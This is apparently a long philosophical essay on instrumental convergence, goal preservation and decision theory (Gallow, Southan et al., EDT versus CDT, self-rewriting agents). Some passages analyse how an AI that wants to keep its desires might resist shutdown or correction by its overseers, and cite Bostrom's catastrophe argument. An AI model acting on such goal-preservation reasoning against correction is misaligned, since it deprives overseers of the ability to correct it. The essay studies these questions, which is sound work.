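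Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* targets the idea of "promoting" a goal, which these arguments use without explaining. Sharadin considers probabilistic accounts, on which promoting a goal means making it more likely, and accounts based on how well the world fits the goal. He argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's conclusion. Nadia doesn't need a theory of promotion, because she only has to compare expected utilities. But her calculation covers one person with known preferences, while Bostrom's thesis is about most possible goals.

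### Gallow's keep-or-change model

To test the general claim, Gallow works out how often an agent's desires would favour keeping those desires if we knew nothing about them in advance. He again uses Sia as the agent and treats its utilities for different worlds as random draws. The utilities are independent of one another and have the same mean, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above the mean as below it. The randomness represents our ignorance of Sia's desires, which Sia itself knows.

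Sia first decides whether to keep or change its desires, and then takes one of two prizes, a or b. This gives four possible worlds, one for each combination of choices. If Sia changes its desires, the new ones will favour a, so it will certainly take a. If it keeps them, it will take whichever prize it now prefers to get with its desires intact. CDT and EDT agree on this because Sia's first choice is evidence about the prize only through its effect on the second.

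Suppose first that Sia cares only about the prize. Half the time it prefers a, and it gets a whether or not it changes its desires. The other half of the time it prefers b, and it should keep its desires, because changing them would get it a instead. So keeping them is never worse and is better half the time.

Gallow also allows Sia to care about whether its desires change, so that changing them can come out ahead. Sia should then keep them if

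max{u(keep, a), u(keep, b)} > u(change, a)

Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires, because keeping them gives it the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it a single world.

He gives no exact figure, but we can derive one if we also assume that the three utilities come from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the three is equally likely to be the largest. Keeping is best if the largest is u(keep, a) or u(keep, b), so the probability that keeping is best is 2/3. With n prizes and new desires that would lead the agent to choose a particular one, the same reasoning gives n/(n + 1), or about 91% for ten prizes.

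These figures depend on the assumption that Sia's utility for getting a with its old desires is independent of its utility for getting a with new ones. An agent that wants a prize would probably want it in both cases. Suppose instead that Sia cares mainly about the prize and has only a faint preference about changing, which is equally likely to be for or against. When Sia prefers b, it keeps its desires. When it prefers a, its choice depends on the faint preference, so it keeps its desires half the time. The probability that it keeps them is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If Sia's feelings about changing were much stronger than its feelings about the prizes, the probability would be close to 1/2.

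Gallow's result also depends on Sia being a sophisticated chooser. If Sia were resolute or could bind itself, it could plan to change its desires and take b anyway, so it could bring about any of the four worlds. If their utilities come from one continuous distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best. Sia keeps its desires in two of the four, so there is no longer a bias toward keeping them. An agent has this reason to protect its desires only if it expects its later self to act on the new ones.

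The model can also include uncertainty about the new desires. Gallow proves that, if the utilities are normally distributed, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If Sia thinks its new desires are equally likely to favour a or b, changing its desires leaves more to chance than when it knows what the new ones will be, and the probability that it keeps its present desires rises from 67% to about 70%.

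Gallow finds a related bias towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take a prize today or wait and choose one of four others, it compares today's prize with the best of the four. When the utilities of all five prizes are identically distributed, it therefore waits 80% of the time. This isn't a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things equal, a resolute Sia with normally distributed desires is much more likely to start with roulette, because most of the available plans begin that way.

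He considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list and expects the mechanism to carry over to many other cases, but he doesn't claim that it carries over to all. He assigns probabilities to the desires Sia might have in a given decision, and he knows of no natural way to assign them to the decisions it might face. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent system would have desires and that they would be like a random draw. If training tends to give a system desires related to its task, we can infer little about that system from the 2/3 figure.

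Bostrom used instrumental convergence to argue that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence. Gallow thinks the biases he found support this conclusion weakly at best. A Sia that wants to keep its desires may resist being shut down by people who want to change those desires, but whether it would harm these people depends on what else it wants and how useful they are to it.

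One critic objected online that Gallow's models contain nothing like the actions on Bostrom's list, and that one-off decisions are irrelevant because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Gallow replied that he had begun with the easy cases, and that he wanted to prove things about every decision, not one particular scenario. However strong the objection is for resources and technology, it is weaker against the keep-or-change model, because that model has two stages and includes keeping one's desires as an action.

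### When changing is the better choice

In Gallow's case of the two buttons, Sia gets the most left presses by giving up its desire for them, though it gains only one press this way, and none if the total is even. If Sia could bind itself, it would do better still by pressing left every time, changing its desires at the first press and then ignoring the new ones.

Payment is a simpler reason to change. If the job is certain to make Nadia fund the opera house, she loses 8 by taking it, so she should accept if the opera house makes a donation to the clinic that does more than 8 worth of good. If the chance of the change is only 60%, her expected loss is 4.8 and a smaller donation is enough. CDT and EDT agree on how large the donation must be, as long as taking the job causes it.

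An agent can also dislike its present preferences. Tom rates an evening at the casino at 5 and an evening at home at 4, but he hates being someone who wants to gamble, so he subtracts 3 from the value of any future in which he still wants to. A course of therapy would remove the desire and leave him content to stay at home. His present preferences favour the therapy, because staying at home after it is worth 4 to him, while without it he will go to the casino, which is worth only 5 − 3 = 2 overall. He doesn't have to believe that his second-order preferences have special authority to reach this conclusion, since he counts them along with everything else he wants.

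### The timing objection

Omohundro and Bostrom would accept all these exceptions, since they claim only that agents will usually have reason to keep their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the reasoning behind that claim. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence argument can use only means-rationality, because it must apply to agents whatever their ends. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

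In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day without pressing it, and the next morning she has no interest in the wall and leaves it half done. It is hard to find a time at which she had the goal and neglected it, because she worked towards it on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

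The objection fits the common "wide-scope" account of coherence between ends and means, on which rationality forbids the combination of intending an end, believing that a certain means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. So someone who drops the end satisfies the requirement. Some philosophers object that the three are not equally rational. Giving up the belief, for instance, seems worse than either of the others. But even if dropping the end is a perfectly good way to become coherent, Marian wasn't trying to become coherent. Her plan for the wall was working, and she had a button that would have protected it.

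When the paper came out, several readers replied online that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she can see that it won't be unless she presses. She therefore has to keep the goal in order to achieve it, and she fails to keep it.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need later. Marian would be irrational, for example, if she threw away her only paintbrush on the first evening. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. While Marian still has the goal, she can't have failed to achieve it by abandoning it, and once she has abandoned it, she can't fail at it because it is no longer her goal.

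The problem with this exception is that an agent can choose bad means to a goal even if it no longer has that goal when the means fail. Suppose Marian wants a blue wall, and knows that she will die in the night and that her apprentice will finish painting it if she leaves him the brush. Throwing the brush away would be a poor way to get a blue wall, even though she will have no goals by morning. Similarly, people write wills because they care now about what will happen after they die.

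Southan and colleagues might also be wrong to infer that Marian is rational just because she is not irrational at any particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. A writer who puts off her book until the next day, every day for thirty years, may make no serious mistake on any one day. This idea applies less well to Marian, because the writer wants throughout the thirty years to have written the book, while Marian wants the blue wall on only one of her two days.

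The first reply is stronger, and it can be made precise using expected utility. Suppose that on the first day Marian assigns a utility of 1 to a blue wall and 0 to an unfinished one, and that she has a 90% chance of finishing if she keeps the goal. Pressing the button has an expected utility of 0.9, and not pressing has an expected utility of 0. She should press it unless pressing has a disutility of more than 0.9. CDT and EDT both give this answer, because the button affects the wall by affecting what she does on the second day. The calculation uses only her first-day preferences, so it doesn't matter that she will have no goal to fail at on the second day if she doesn't press.

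A defender of the timing objection could say that this misdescribes what Marian wants. Perhaps she wants the wall to be blue only if she still has that goal. One reader who replied online expressed the difference with two formulas. Let V_0 be the agent's utility function now, V_t its utility function at a later time t, and s_t the state of the world at that time. The agent could maximise the expected value of either

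Σ_t V_0(s_t) or Σ_t V_t(s_t)

An agent that maximises the sum with V_0 scores the whole future by its present function, so it usually has reason to protect that function. An agent that maximises the sum with V_t has no such reason, but it has a reason to replace its function with one that is easier to satisfy, like the person offered the pill for counting blades of grass. Southan and colleagues don't want that result either. They claim only that it isn't irrational to abandon a goal, not that agents have any reason to do it. Theorems about self-modifying agents rely on the same distinction between scoring the future with V_0 and scoring it with V_t.

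Such a permission is hard to derive from expected utility. Let z be the value that Marian now gives to a future in which she has lost the goal and the wall is unfinished. If pressing the button is free and worth 0.9, she should press it when z is below 0.9 and not press it when z is above. Both options are permissible only if z is exactly 0.9. If all she wants is a blue wall, z is 0. If she thinks an unfinished wall is no loss once she has stopped caring, z may be as high as 1, and then she has a positive reason to let the goal go.

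Scoring the decision when she makes it therefore answers the timing objection for any agent that maximises expected utility by its present preferences, as standard CDT and EDT tell it to. Southan and colleagues are still right that requiring coherence between ends and means does not by itself forbid dropping an end. Goal preservation follows only if we also assume that the agent cares now about how things turn out later, whether or not it will still care then.

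Many people who expect AI systems to protect their goals think this addition is harmless. Some respondents to the paper argued that a system indifferent to whether its goal was ever achieved wouldn't really have a goal. Others argued that developers will probably build systems that care about future outcomes, because humans care about them and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. The second argument may be right, but it depends on what people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a mind quite unlike ours.

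## When the decision to change is evidence about something it does not cause

Nadia's decision about the job mattered only because of what it would lead her to do the following year. When Sia had a hidden fault, its willingness to change was also a symptom of that fault, which the change didn't affect. CDT and EDT disagreed for this reason.

### A hidden trait

In this invented example, Owen likes rich food, and a clinic offers him a treatment that would make him prefer plain food. The change would save him money and is worth 10 by his present preferences. He knows that half of all people carry a hidden trait that will make them seriously ill in old age, an outcome he rates at −100. The trait also makes people dissatisfied with their tastes, so 80% of those with it accept the treatment, compared with 20% of those without it. The treatment has no effect on the trait or the illness.

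If Owen accepts, the probability that he has the trait is

P(trait | accept) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and if he declines, it is 0.2 by the same reasoning. EDT uses these two figures, while CDT uses 0.5 for both options:

V(accept) = 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70

V(decline) = −0.2 × 100 = −20

U(accept) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

U(decline) = −0.5 × 100 = −50

So EDT tells Owen to decline and CDT tells him to accept, although both judge the outcome by his present preferences.

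An evidentialist can point out that people who accept average −70 and people who decline average −20. A causal decision theorist will want to separate people with the trait from people without it.

| | Accepts | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | −90 | −100 |
| Lacks the trait | 10 | 0 |

In each row, accepting is better by 10. People who decline do better on average only because fewer of them had the trait to begin with.

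The paper *Egan and Agents* develops this into a more general complaint, using Huw Price's example of Coco, who loves chocolate and gets migraines. An earlier bodily state causes both the chocolate eating and the migraines, but eating chocolate doesn't cause the migraines. The paper's complaint, applied to Owen, is that he can tell in advance that EDT will mislead him. EDT makes declining look safer than it is if he has the trait, and accepting look more dangerous than it is if he lacks it. Either way, the two options differ in value mainly because of a difference in risk that he knows doesn't exist. The paper proposes that Owen keep the evidential formula but, for this decision only, use the same probability of the trait for both options. The default is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.5, so he would accept.

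An evidentialist can correctly reply that 0.8 and 0.2 are how confident Owen should be of having the trait after each choice. The causal decision theorist doesn't dispute this. She objects that choosing by those figures is managing the news, which means choosing an option because it would be good evidence about the trait, even though it has no effect on whether he has it.

The size of the correlation matters to EDT. Let g be the gap between the two conditional probabilities:

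g = P(trait | accept) − P(trait | decline)

V(accept) − V(decline) = 10 − 100g

Here g is 0.6. Under EDT, Owen should accept only if g is below 0.1, which would be true, for example, if 54% of people with the trait accepted and 46% of people without it did.

EDT doesn't always favour keeping one's preferences in cases like this. Suppose the trait made people cling to their tastes, so that 80% of those who had it declined. Declining would then be evidence that Owen had the trait, and EDT would favour accepting even if the treatment were worth −10 to him, because accepting would have an expected value of −30 and declining −80. CDT would favour declining such a treatment, with an expected value of −50 for declining and −60 for accepting.

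### Ten copies

In the second invented case, ten identical copies of a program share a network, and each cares only about finishing its own jobs. Their engineers offer each copy the same change to its utility function, which would make it value speed for its own sake. A copy that changes gains 2 by its present preferences, because its jobs will finish sooner. But it also slows down the other nine, and each of them loses 1.

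The copies run the same code on the same inputs, so they all make the same choice. If a copy learns that it accepts, it should expect the other nine to accept too, which gives it 2 − 9 = −7. If it learns that it declines, it should expect 0. Under EDT, each copy should therefore decline.

A copy that follows CDT uses the same expectation about the others to evaluate both accepting and declining. If it expects m of them to accept, accepting is worth 2 − m and declining is worth −m. Accepting is better by 2 whatever m is, so all ten copies accept and each ends up with −7.

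*Can you control the past?*, an essay that rejects CDT, relies mainly on a two-agent version of this case. Two deterministic copies in separate rooms can each send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Each room has a whiteboard, and the copies could not write different things on them even to win ten million dollars. The essay objects that CDT compares the options using payoffs the agent has no reason to expect. In the case of the ten copies, suppose a copy initially thinks each of the others has a 1% chance of accepting. CDT then values accepting at 2 − 0.09 = 1.91, although a copy that accepts is certain to get −7.

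The causal decision theorist can answer that a copy's loss comes from what the other nine do, which its own choice does not affect. She can agree that if one copy could bind all ten to decline, the copies would do better and under CDT it should do so, but she denies that a copy binds the others by declining.

EDT can give the same advice when the copies are less exact. Suppose each of the others has a probability r of making the same choice as this one, whichever choice that is. Then

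V(accept) = 2 − 9r

V(decline) = −9(1 − r)

Declining has the higher news value when r is above 11/18, or about 61%. Small differences between the copies, such as hat colour, might leave r well above this, but other differences might not. For example, the essay considers a light that tells an agent its copy has already chosen. Some people who see such a light start to think they may as well please themselves, so a choice made after seeing it may be weaker evidence about a copy that didn't see it.

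### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists would rather not defend declining in cases like Owen's. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the 1980s that EDT, properly applied, gives the same advice as CDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses "tickle" to mean a reliable signal of the hidden state that the agent can notice before choosing.

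Suppose that the trait affects people's choices only by giving them an urge to change their tastes. Of those who have the trait, 80% feel the urge, as do 20% of those who lack it. So far, everyone with the urge has accepted the treatment and everyone else has declined. Owen can tell whether he feels the urge. If he does, the probability that he has the trait is 0.8, and if he doesn't, it is 0.2. In either case, whether he then accepts or declines gives him no further evidence about the trait.

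| What Owen notices | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| An itch to change | 10 − 80 = −70 | −80 |
| No itch | 10 − 20 = −10 | −20 |

EDT now recommends accepting in both cases, by a margin of 10. CDT gives the same four figures because it starts from the same updated probabilities. The −70 that counted against accepting under EDT still applies if Owen feels the itch, but declining no longer offers a way to avoid it.

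*Can you control the past?* illustrates this reasoning with an everyday example from Arif Ahmed. A man wakes up to find all his clocks broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are often late already, but many of them run because they know they are late. He knows he would be running because he has no idea what time it is, so running isn't a sign that he is late.

Eells thought that sophisticated agents always have something like a tickle available, namely knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. If Owen is rational, he argued, a hidden trait can influence his choice only by influencing what he believes and wants. Write M for a full description of those motives. Once Owen knows M,

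P(trait | accept and M) = P(trait | decline and M) = P(trait | M)

so g is zero and V equals U. Jeffrey had a similar idea but didn't need a common cause. He held that an agent chooses on the basis of the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, and that the act itself adds no evidence to those.

### Whether the defence changes the case

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* objects that the tickle defence replaces the original problem with a different one, in which the trait makes people feel like accepting the treatment instead of making them accept it. If the trait acts on the choice itself, Owen has no feeling to consult, and declining is the only good sign available to him.

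Eells would ask how a trait could lead a rational person to accept other than through his beliefs and desires. One answer, from the discussion below the essay, is that the trait might affect which arguments he finds convincing. Perhaps people with the trait tend to find CDT persuasive and people without it tend to prefer EDT. Owen's conclusion that he should accept would then be a symptom of the trait, however carefully he had examined his appetite for plain food.

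Whether the figures of 80% and 20% apply to Owen also depends on what the earlier patients knew. If they had never heard of the correlation and followed their inclinations, Owen is unlike them. Declining because of an argument about conditional probabilities wouldn't show that he lacks the trait, and the essay agrees that an evidential reasoner should then take the benefit. If the earlier patients knew everything Owen knows and the correlation still held among them, his reasoning doesn't exempt him from it.

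One reader replied that the second possibility is close to a contradiction. If all the patients had reasoned by EDT, they would all have declined, with or without the trait, and there would have been no correlation. The correlation can exist only if the trait affects how people reason, or if some of them don't act on their reasoning. This reply seems right, and it narrows the cases in which the tickle defence fails. For it to fail in Owen's case, he must believe that the trait can bypass or distort his deliberation, and a statistical link found in people who never deliberated isn't enough.

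### Skyrms and Huttegger on deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that an agent will know its own motives by the time it acts, but they said little about how it learns them. Brian Skyrms modelled this process and found that it could stall. Huttegger presents Skyrms's model and his own using Newcomb's problem. Owen's decision has the same structure, with accepting the treatment in place of taking both boxes.

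Let x be Owen's current probability that he will end up accepting. In Skyrms's model, x rises while accepting has a higher news value than declining, and falls while it has a lower one. The model also assumes that g, the gap between the two conditional probabilities, shrinks smoothly to zero as x approaches either 0 or 1. When Owen is almost sure what he will do, he has already learned almost everything he could learn from his choice.

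Suppose g = 2.4x(1 − x), which is 0.6 when Owen is evenly divided. His options have equal news value when g is 0.1, which happens when x is about 0.04 or 0.96. Starting from 0.5, Owen leans towards declining, and x falls until it reaches 0.04. If it fell any further, g would drop below 0.1, accepting would look better, and x would rise again. Owen therefore becomes nearly certain that he will decline, but never completely certain. He becomes certain of accepting only if he starts out more than 96% confident that he will accept. CDT recommends accepting wherever he starts, so this does not reconcile EDT with CDT.

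Eells responded by adding a sense of urgency to the model, which pushes the agent out of indecision as the time to act approaches. Huttegger objects that a sense of urgency is not part of EDT, so adding one amounts to a new decision theory.

Huttegger's own solution is to drop the assumption that ties g to x. When Skyrms's process comes to rest, g is still 0.1, so Owen's choice would still be evidence about the trait. Huttegger sees no reason for a careful agent to stop deliberating there just because two options are tied. He treats the conditional probabilities as separate quantities and assumes that they move towards each other as long as Owen keeps learning about his motives, however sure he is of what he will do. Owen may lean towards declining at first, but once g falls below 0.1, accepting has the higher news value, and x rises until he is certain that he will accept. Huttegger finds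 that deliberation leads to the causal answer from almost any starting point, and that even a slight push towards independence would move an agent out of Skyrms's state of indecision.

This result depends largely on the assumption that g keeps shrinking, and Huttegger doesn't claim that it always will. For Owen, g only has to fall below 0.1. But if he believes that something other than his motives is influencing him, g may settle above that, and under EDT he should still decline. Huttegger says an agent acts with "integrity" when its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it accepts as correct. He concludes that the two theories conflict only for agents who don't expect to act with integrity.

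David Lewis had similarly granted in 1981 that Newcomb problems can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He thought this was beside the point, because he wanted a theory that would also guide people who are only partly rational. Huttegger answers that we should compare the theories in their best versions, and that a causal agent without integrity has a problem too, because she may choose correctly for the wrong reasons. Comparing the best versions is a fair way to judge two ideals of rationality, but it is less help to Owen, who is wondering whether to change what he wants and may have good grounds to doubt that he knows why the change appeals to him.

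### Agents that cannot inspect their motives

The robots that Demski describes in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* lack this self-knowledge by design. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another part uses its utility function to calculate expected utilities. The first part has no information about the utility function and can't observe the calculation. Half of the robots, the smoke-lovers, gain 10 from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and will destroy them whether or not they smoke. Every robot rates being destroyed at −100.

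A smoke-lover that follows CDT will smoke, because smoking has no effect on the hunter. For one that follows EDT, the choice depends on how often smoke-lovers smoke. If they smoked freely, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being on the list. If they smoked no more than the others, who smoke only when they occasionally act at random, smoking would be no evidence of this, and it would be worth doing for the 10. A reader calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, the gain from smoking and the evidence of being on the list balance when smoke-lovers smoke about one and a half times as often as the others. Smoking then raises a robot's probability of destruction from 50% to 60%, which cancels the 10 it would gain. If the others smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time, so they nearly always forgo the 10 even though smoking would not harm them.

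The tickle defence can't help these robots because knowing their own utility function is what would make their choice uninformative, and they have no access to it. Letting them rewrite themselves doesn't clearly help either. As the discussion of the example showed, a robot's choice of a new utility function for its successor would also be evidence about its current one.

*Can you control the past?* reports Paul Christiano's response that any decision procedure can produce a bad-looking choice when the agent is missing a critical fact. The essay doesn't accept this response, because refusing to smoke here seems like a mistake that an agent should be able to avoid even without fully understanding its own psychology. Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed but considers them a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems and a reasonable model of one kind of human ignorance.

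This kind of ignorance can cause problems for CDT too. Another reader changed the payoffs so that the robots don't mind being destroyed, and smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that is about to be destroyed but −90 to one that survives and falls ill. The other robots always lose by smoking. A smoke-lover following CDT gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. EDT recommends smoking, because only a smoke-lover would ever do it and every smoke-lover will be destroyed. A third reader defended abstaining as sensible for a robot that can't tell which type it is. The example still shows that an agent's choice can be useful evidence about its motives, and that CDT ignores this evidence.

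### Whether the defence reaches the copies

Jeffrey applied his version of the defence to the two prisoners. He argued that a prisoner who has finished deliberating knows nearly as much about the other's choice as he will after acting. This is plausible if the prisoners share only their motives, because each can then infer from his own motives what the other will probably do, and his choice gives him no further evidence.

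The ten copies are different, because each is certain that all of them will choose alike. Let x now be a copy's probability that it will accept. For any x strictly between 0 and 1,

P(the others accept | this copy accepts) = 1

P(the others accept | this copy declines) = 0

Learning about its motives can change x, but it can't narrow the gap between these two figures unless the copy stops believing that the others will match it. EDT therefore still compares −7 with 0. The formula fails only if x is exactly 0 or 1, because one of the options then has probability zero. Huttegger handles such points by requiring their values to be continuous with those at nearby points, which again gives −7 and 0 here. For inexact copies, the defence works to the extent that knowing its motives lowers a copy's r below 61%.

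*Can you control the past?* draws another contrast between the two cases by imagining that the agent can repeat the choice. Suppose Owen lived his life a million times and declined the treatment every time. Half of all people have the trait, and he couldn't keep turning out to lack it unless his choice somehow controlled it. So the correlation between his choice and the trait would probably break down if he could experiment freely. The copies could experiment as much as they liked, for any reason or none, and their choices would still match every time.

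An evidentialist therefore has to decide how far to rely on the tickle defence. A version of EDT that always took account of every influence on the agent's choice would allow Owen to have his treatment. But according to the essay, this version would probably barely differ from CDT and might no longer recommend cooperation between copies, which is a large part of EDT's appeal.

### When later preferences count as well

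So far, Owen and the copies have judged everything by their present preferences. If an agent also gives weight to its later preferences, its choice can be evidence about what those preferences will be, just as accepting Job B was evidence that the job-seeker was adaptable.

In a third invented case, Ines is considering a long retreat that would give her a taste for solitude. She now rates going at 4 and staying at home at 5. By middle age she will have become either easy or hard to please, with equal probability, depending on a temperament that hasn't shown itself yet and that the retreat won't affect. If she is easy to please, she will rate her life at 7 if she went and 8 if she didn't. If she is hard to please, she will rate it at 1 if she went and 2 if she didn't. Putting all these ratings on one scale is again a large assumption. Of the people who will become easy to please, 80% go on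 such retreats, compared with 20% of the others.

Going on the retreat would therefore raise her probability of having an easily pleased later self to 0.8, and staying at home would lower it to 0.2. If she counts only her later preferences, EDT gives

V(go) = 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8

V(stay) = 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2

while CDT uses 0.5 throughout and gives 4 for going and 5 for staying. If she uses a weighted average, with weight λ on her later self, the evidential values are 4 + 1.8λ for going and 5 − 1.8λ for staying. EDT tells her to go if λ is above about 0.28. CDT tells her to stay whatever λ is.

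Above 0.28, EDT recommends going, even though her present self rates the change as worse by 1 and so would each of her possible later selves. It does so only because going is good news about which of those later selves will exist.

One of the replies to Demski's example contains a similar formula for an agent that is unsure what it wants already. It scores each act a by every utility function U_i that the agent might have, weighted by the probability of having that function given the act:

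Σ_i P(U_i | a) · E[U_i | a]

Here E[U_i | a] is the expected value of U_i given the act a. The formula removes the problem for the robots. Both types now do the same calculation, so they behave alike apart from random acts, and smoking is no longer evidence of a robot's type. They all smoke, since 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 is better than the −50 for not smoking. But the formula creates the problem for Ines, because her temperament affects whether she goes.

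The tickle defence can still help her if the temperament influences her choice only through feelings that she can already notice. Suppose that, given these feelings, the probability that she will be easy to please is m. Then m is the same whether she goes or stays, so staying is better by 1 for every value of λ, and EDT, like CDT, recommends staying at home.

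## Changing preferences because a predictor reads them

Unlike the cases of Owen and Ines, the cases in this section involve a predictor that forecasts what the agent will choose and acts on the forecast. The forecast may depend on what the agent wants, so an agent that can change its preferences may be able to change what the predictor does.

Petra, another invented character, cares only about money. She is about to face Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. First she can take a free pill that would make her value taking one box for its own sake, as much as an extra $2,000. She would then leave the $1,000 behind under either theory. She doesn't value taking one box for its own sake now, so when she decides about the pill, she uses the $2,000 only to predict what she would do after taking it.

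We can vary two details. The predictor may make its prediction before or after Petra decides about the pill. If it predicts before, it also takes into account what she will decide. The large prize may be in a sealed box, or both boxes may be transparent, so that she sees their contents after deciding about the pill but before choosing which boxes to take. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) discusses a transparent version due to Gary Drescher, in which the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box after seeing the million inside.

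| Boxes and prediction | Advice under CDT | Advice under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, prediction after the pill decision | Take the pill: $990,000 against $11,000 | Indifferent: $990,000 either way |
| Sealed, prediction before it | Refuse: the pill costs her $1,000 | Indifferent: $990,000 either way |
| Transparent, prediction after it | Take the pill: $990,000 against $11,000 | Take the pill: $990,000 against $11,000 |
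| Transparent, prediction before it | Refuse: the pill costs her $1,000 | Take the pill: $990,000 against $11,000 |

### Why the advice differs

If the boxes are sealed and the prediction is made after Petra decides whether to take the pill, the pill would cause her to take one box and cause the predictor to expect this. Under CDT, taking the pill therefore has an expected payoff of $990,000, the average for people who take one box. If she refuses it, she will follow CDT and take both boxes, and the predictor will probably have foreseen that. Her expected payoff is then only $11,000, the average for people who take both, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the pill. If she follows EDT, she will take one box anyway, so the pill adds nothing and she should refuse it even if it costs only a dollar.

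If the prediction comes first, the pill can't affect what is in the sealed box. Let p be Petra's probability that the box is full. Under CDT, taking the pill is worth p × $1,000,000, and refusing it is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, because she will then take both boxes. For example, if she is sure that she will refuse, p is 0.01, so taking the pill is worth $10,000 and refusing it is worth $11,000. If she follows EDT, she is again indifferent, because she expects to take one box with or without the pill, and taking one box is evidence that the sealed box is full.

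Making the boxes transparent changes what EDT recommends without the pill. Once Petra can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, and taking both boxes gets her another $1,000. The predictor can foresee this, so without the pill she can expect only $11,000. With the pill, she would leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million, so she can expect $990,000. If the prediction comes after she takes the pill, both theories recommend taking it because it would cause the predictor to fill the box.

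If the predictor has already made its prediction, only EDT recommends taking the pill. Petra hasn't looked in the boxes yet, so taking the pill is good evidence that she will find the million. Under CDT, this evidence is irrelevant, and only the $1,000 she would give up counts. If she had already seen what was in the boxes, EDT wouldn't recommend the pill either, which is one reason an evidential agent might pay to avoid information.

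The table assumes that Petra's choices remain evidence about the prediction after she has examined her motives. If the tickle defence worked here, she could already infer the prediction from what she wanted, and her choice would give her no further evidence about it. EDT would then give the same advice as CDT in all four cases.

Petra may not know when the prediction takes place. Let s be her probability that it comes after the pill decision. Under CDT, the pill gains her $979,000 if it does and loses her $1,000 if it doesn't, so she should take it when

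979,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

This holds when s is above 1/980, or about 0.1%, so a causal agent would take the pill even if it was almost certain the prediction had already been made.

### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Petra could do better by changing how she makes decisions. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what decision rule an agent using causal decision theory would choose if it could rewrite itself to follow any rule.

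The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program. If both copies cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program can rewrite itself before it is copied, and each copy can do so again afterwards.

CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, but recommends against the same rewrite afterward. A rewrite before the copying will carry over to both copies, so it causes each of them to get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, as with the ten copies, one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so a copy that rewrote itself to cooperate would only reduce its own payoff by 1.

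The program's preferences stay the same throughout, and only the causal effects of the rewrite change. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently, its "optimization target". A causal agent's optimization target can drift while its preferences stay fixed, and CDT recommends preventing this drift.

A causal agent that can rewrite itself at time t should make itself act, from then on, in whatever way it would have been best to settle on at t. The best way is judged by what settling on it would have caused, as things stood at t. In Newcomb's problem, an ordinary causal agent considers what taking one box would cause now, while the rewritten agent considers what would have followed if it had been built at t to take one box. If the predictor examined the agent after t, one effect of building it that way would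 have been a full box.

According to *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, this successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original causal agent and inferred what the successor would do. Any further agents it builds will treat the same moment as special.

Whether the rewritten agent takes one box or both depends on whether the rewrite causally affects the prediction. Suppose Petra were a program that rewrote itself on Monday. If a predictor examined the new code on Tuesday, the rewritten Petra would take one box. If the predictor instead worked on Friday from a copy of the code saved on Sunday, she would take both boxes, even though the prediction came after the rewrite.

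Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call Retro Blackmail to show how someone could exploit this. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and a computer virus that, if deployed, will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will deploy the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse.

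If the agent predictably took that chance, the researcher would learn from the old code that threats wouldn't work, and he would leave the agent alone. But CDT recommends against the rewrite. The researcher bases his prediction on the old code, which the agent can no longer affect, and if the virus arrives, paying costs $50 million less than refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that the researcher expects it to pay would give up $49 million to avoid being changed. CDT's preferred successor has the same weakness if the researcher copied the old code before the successor existed.

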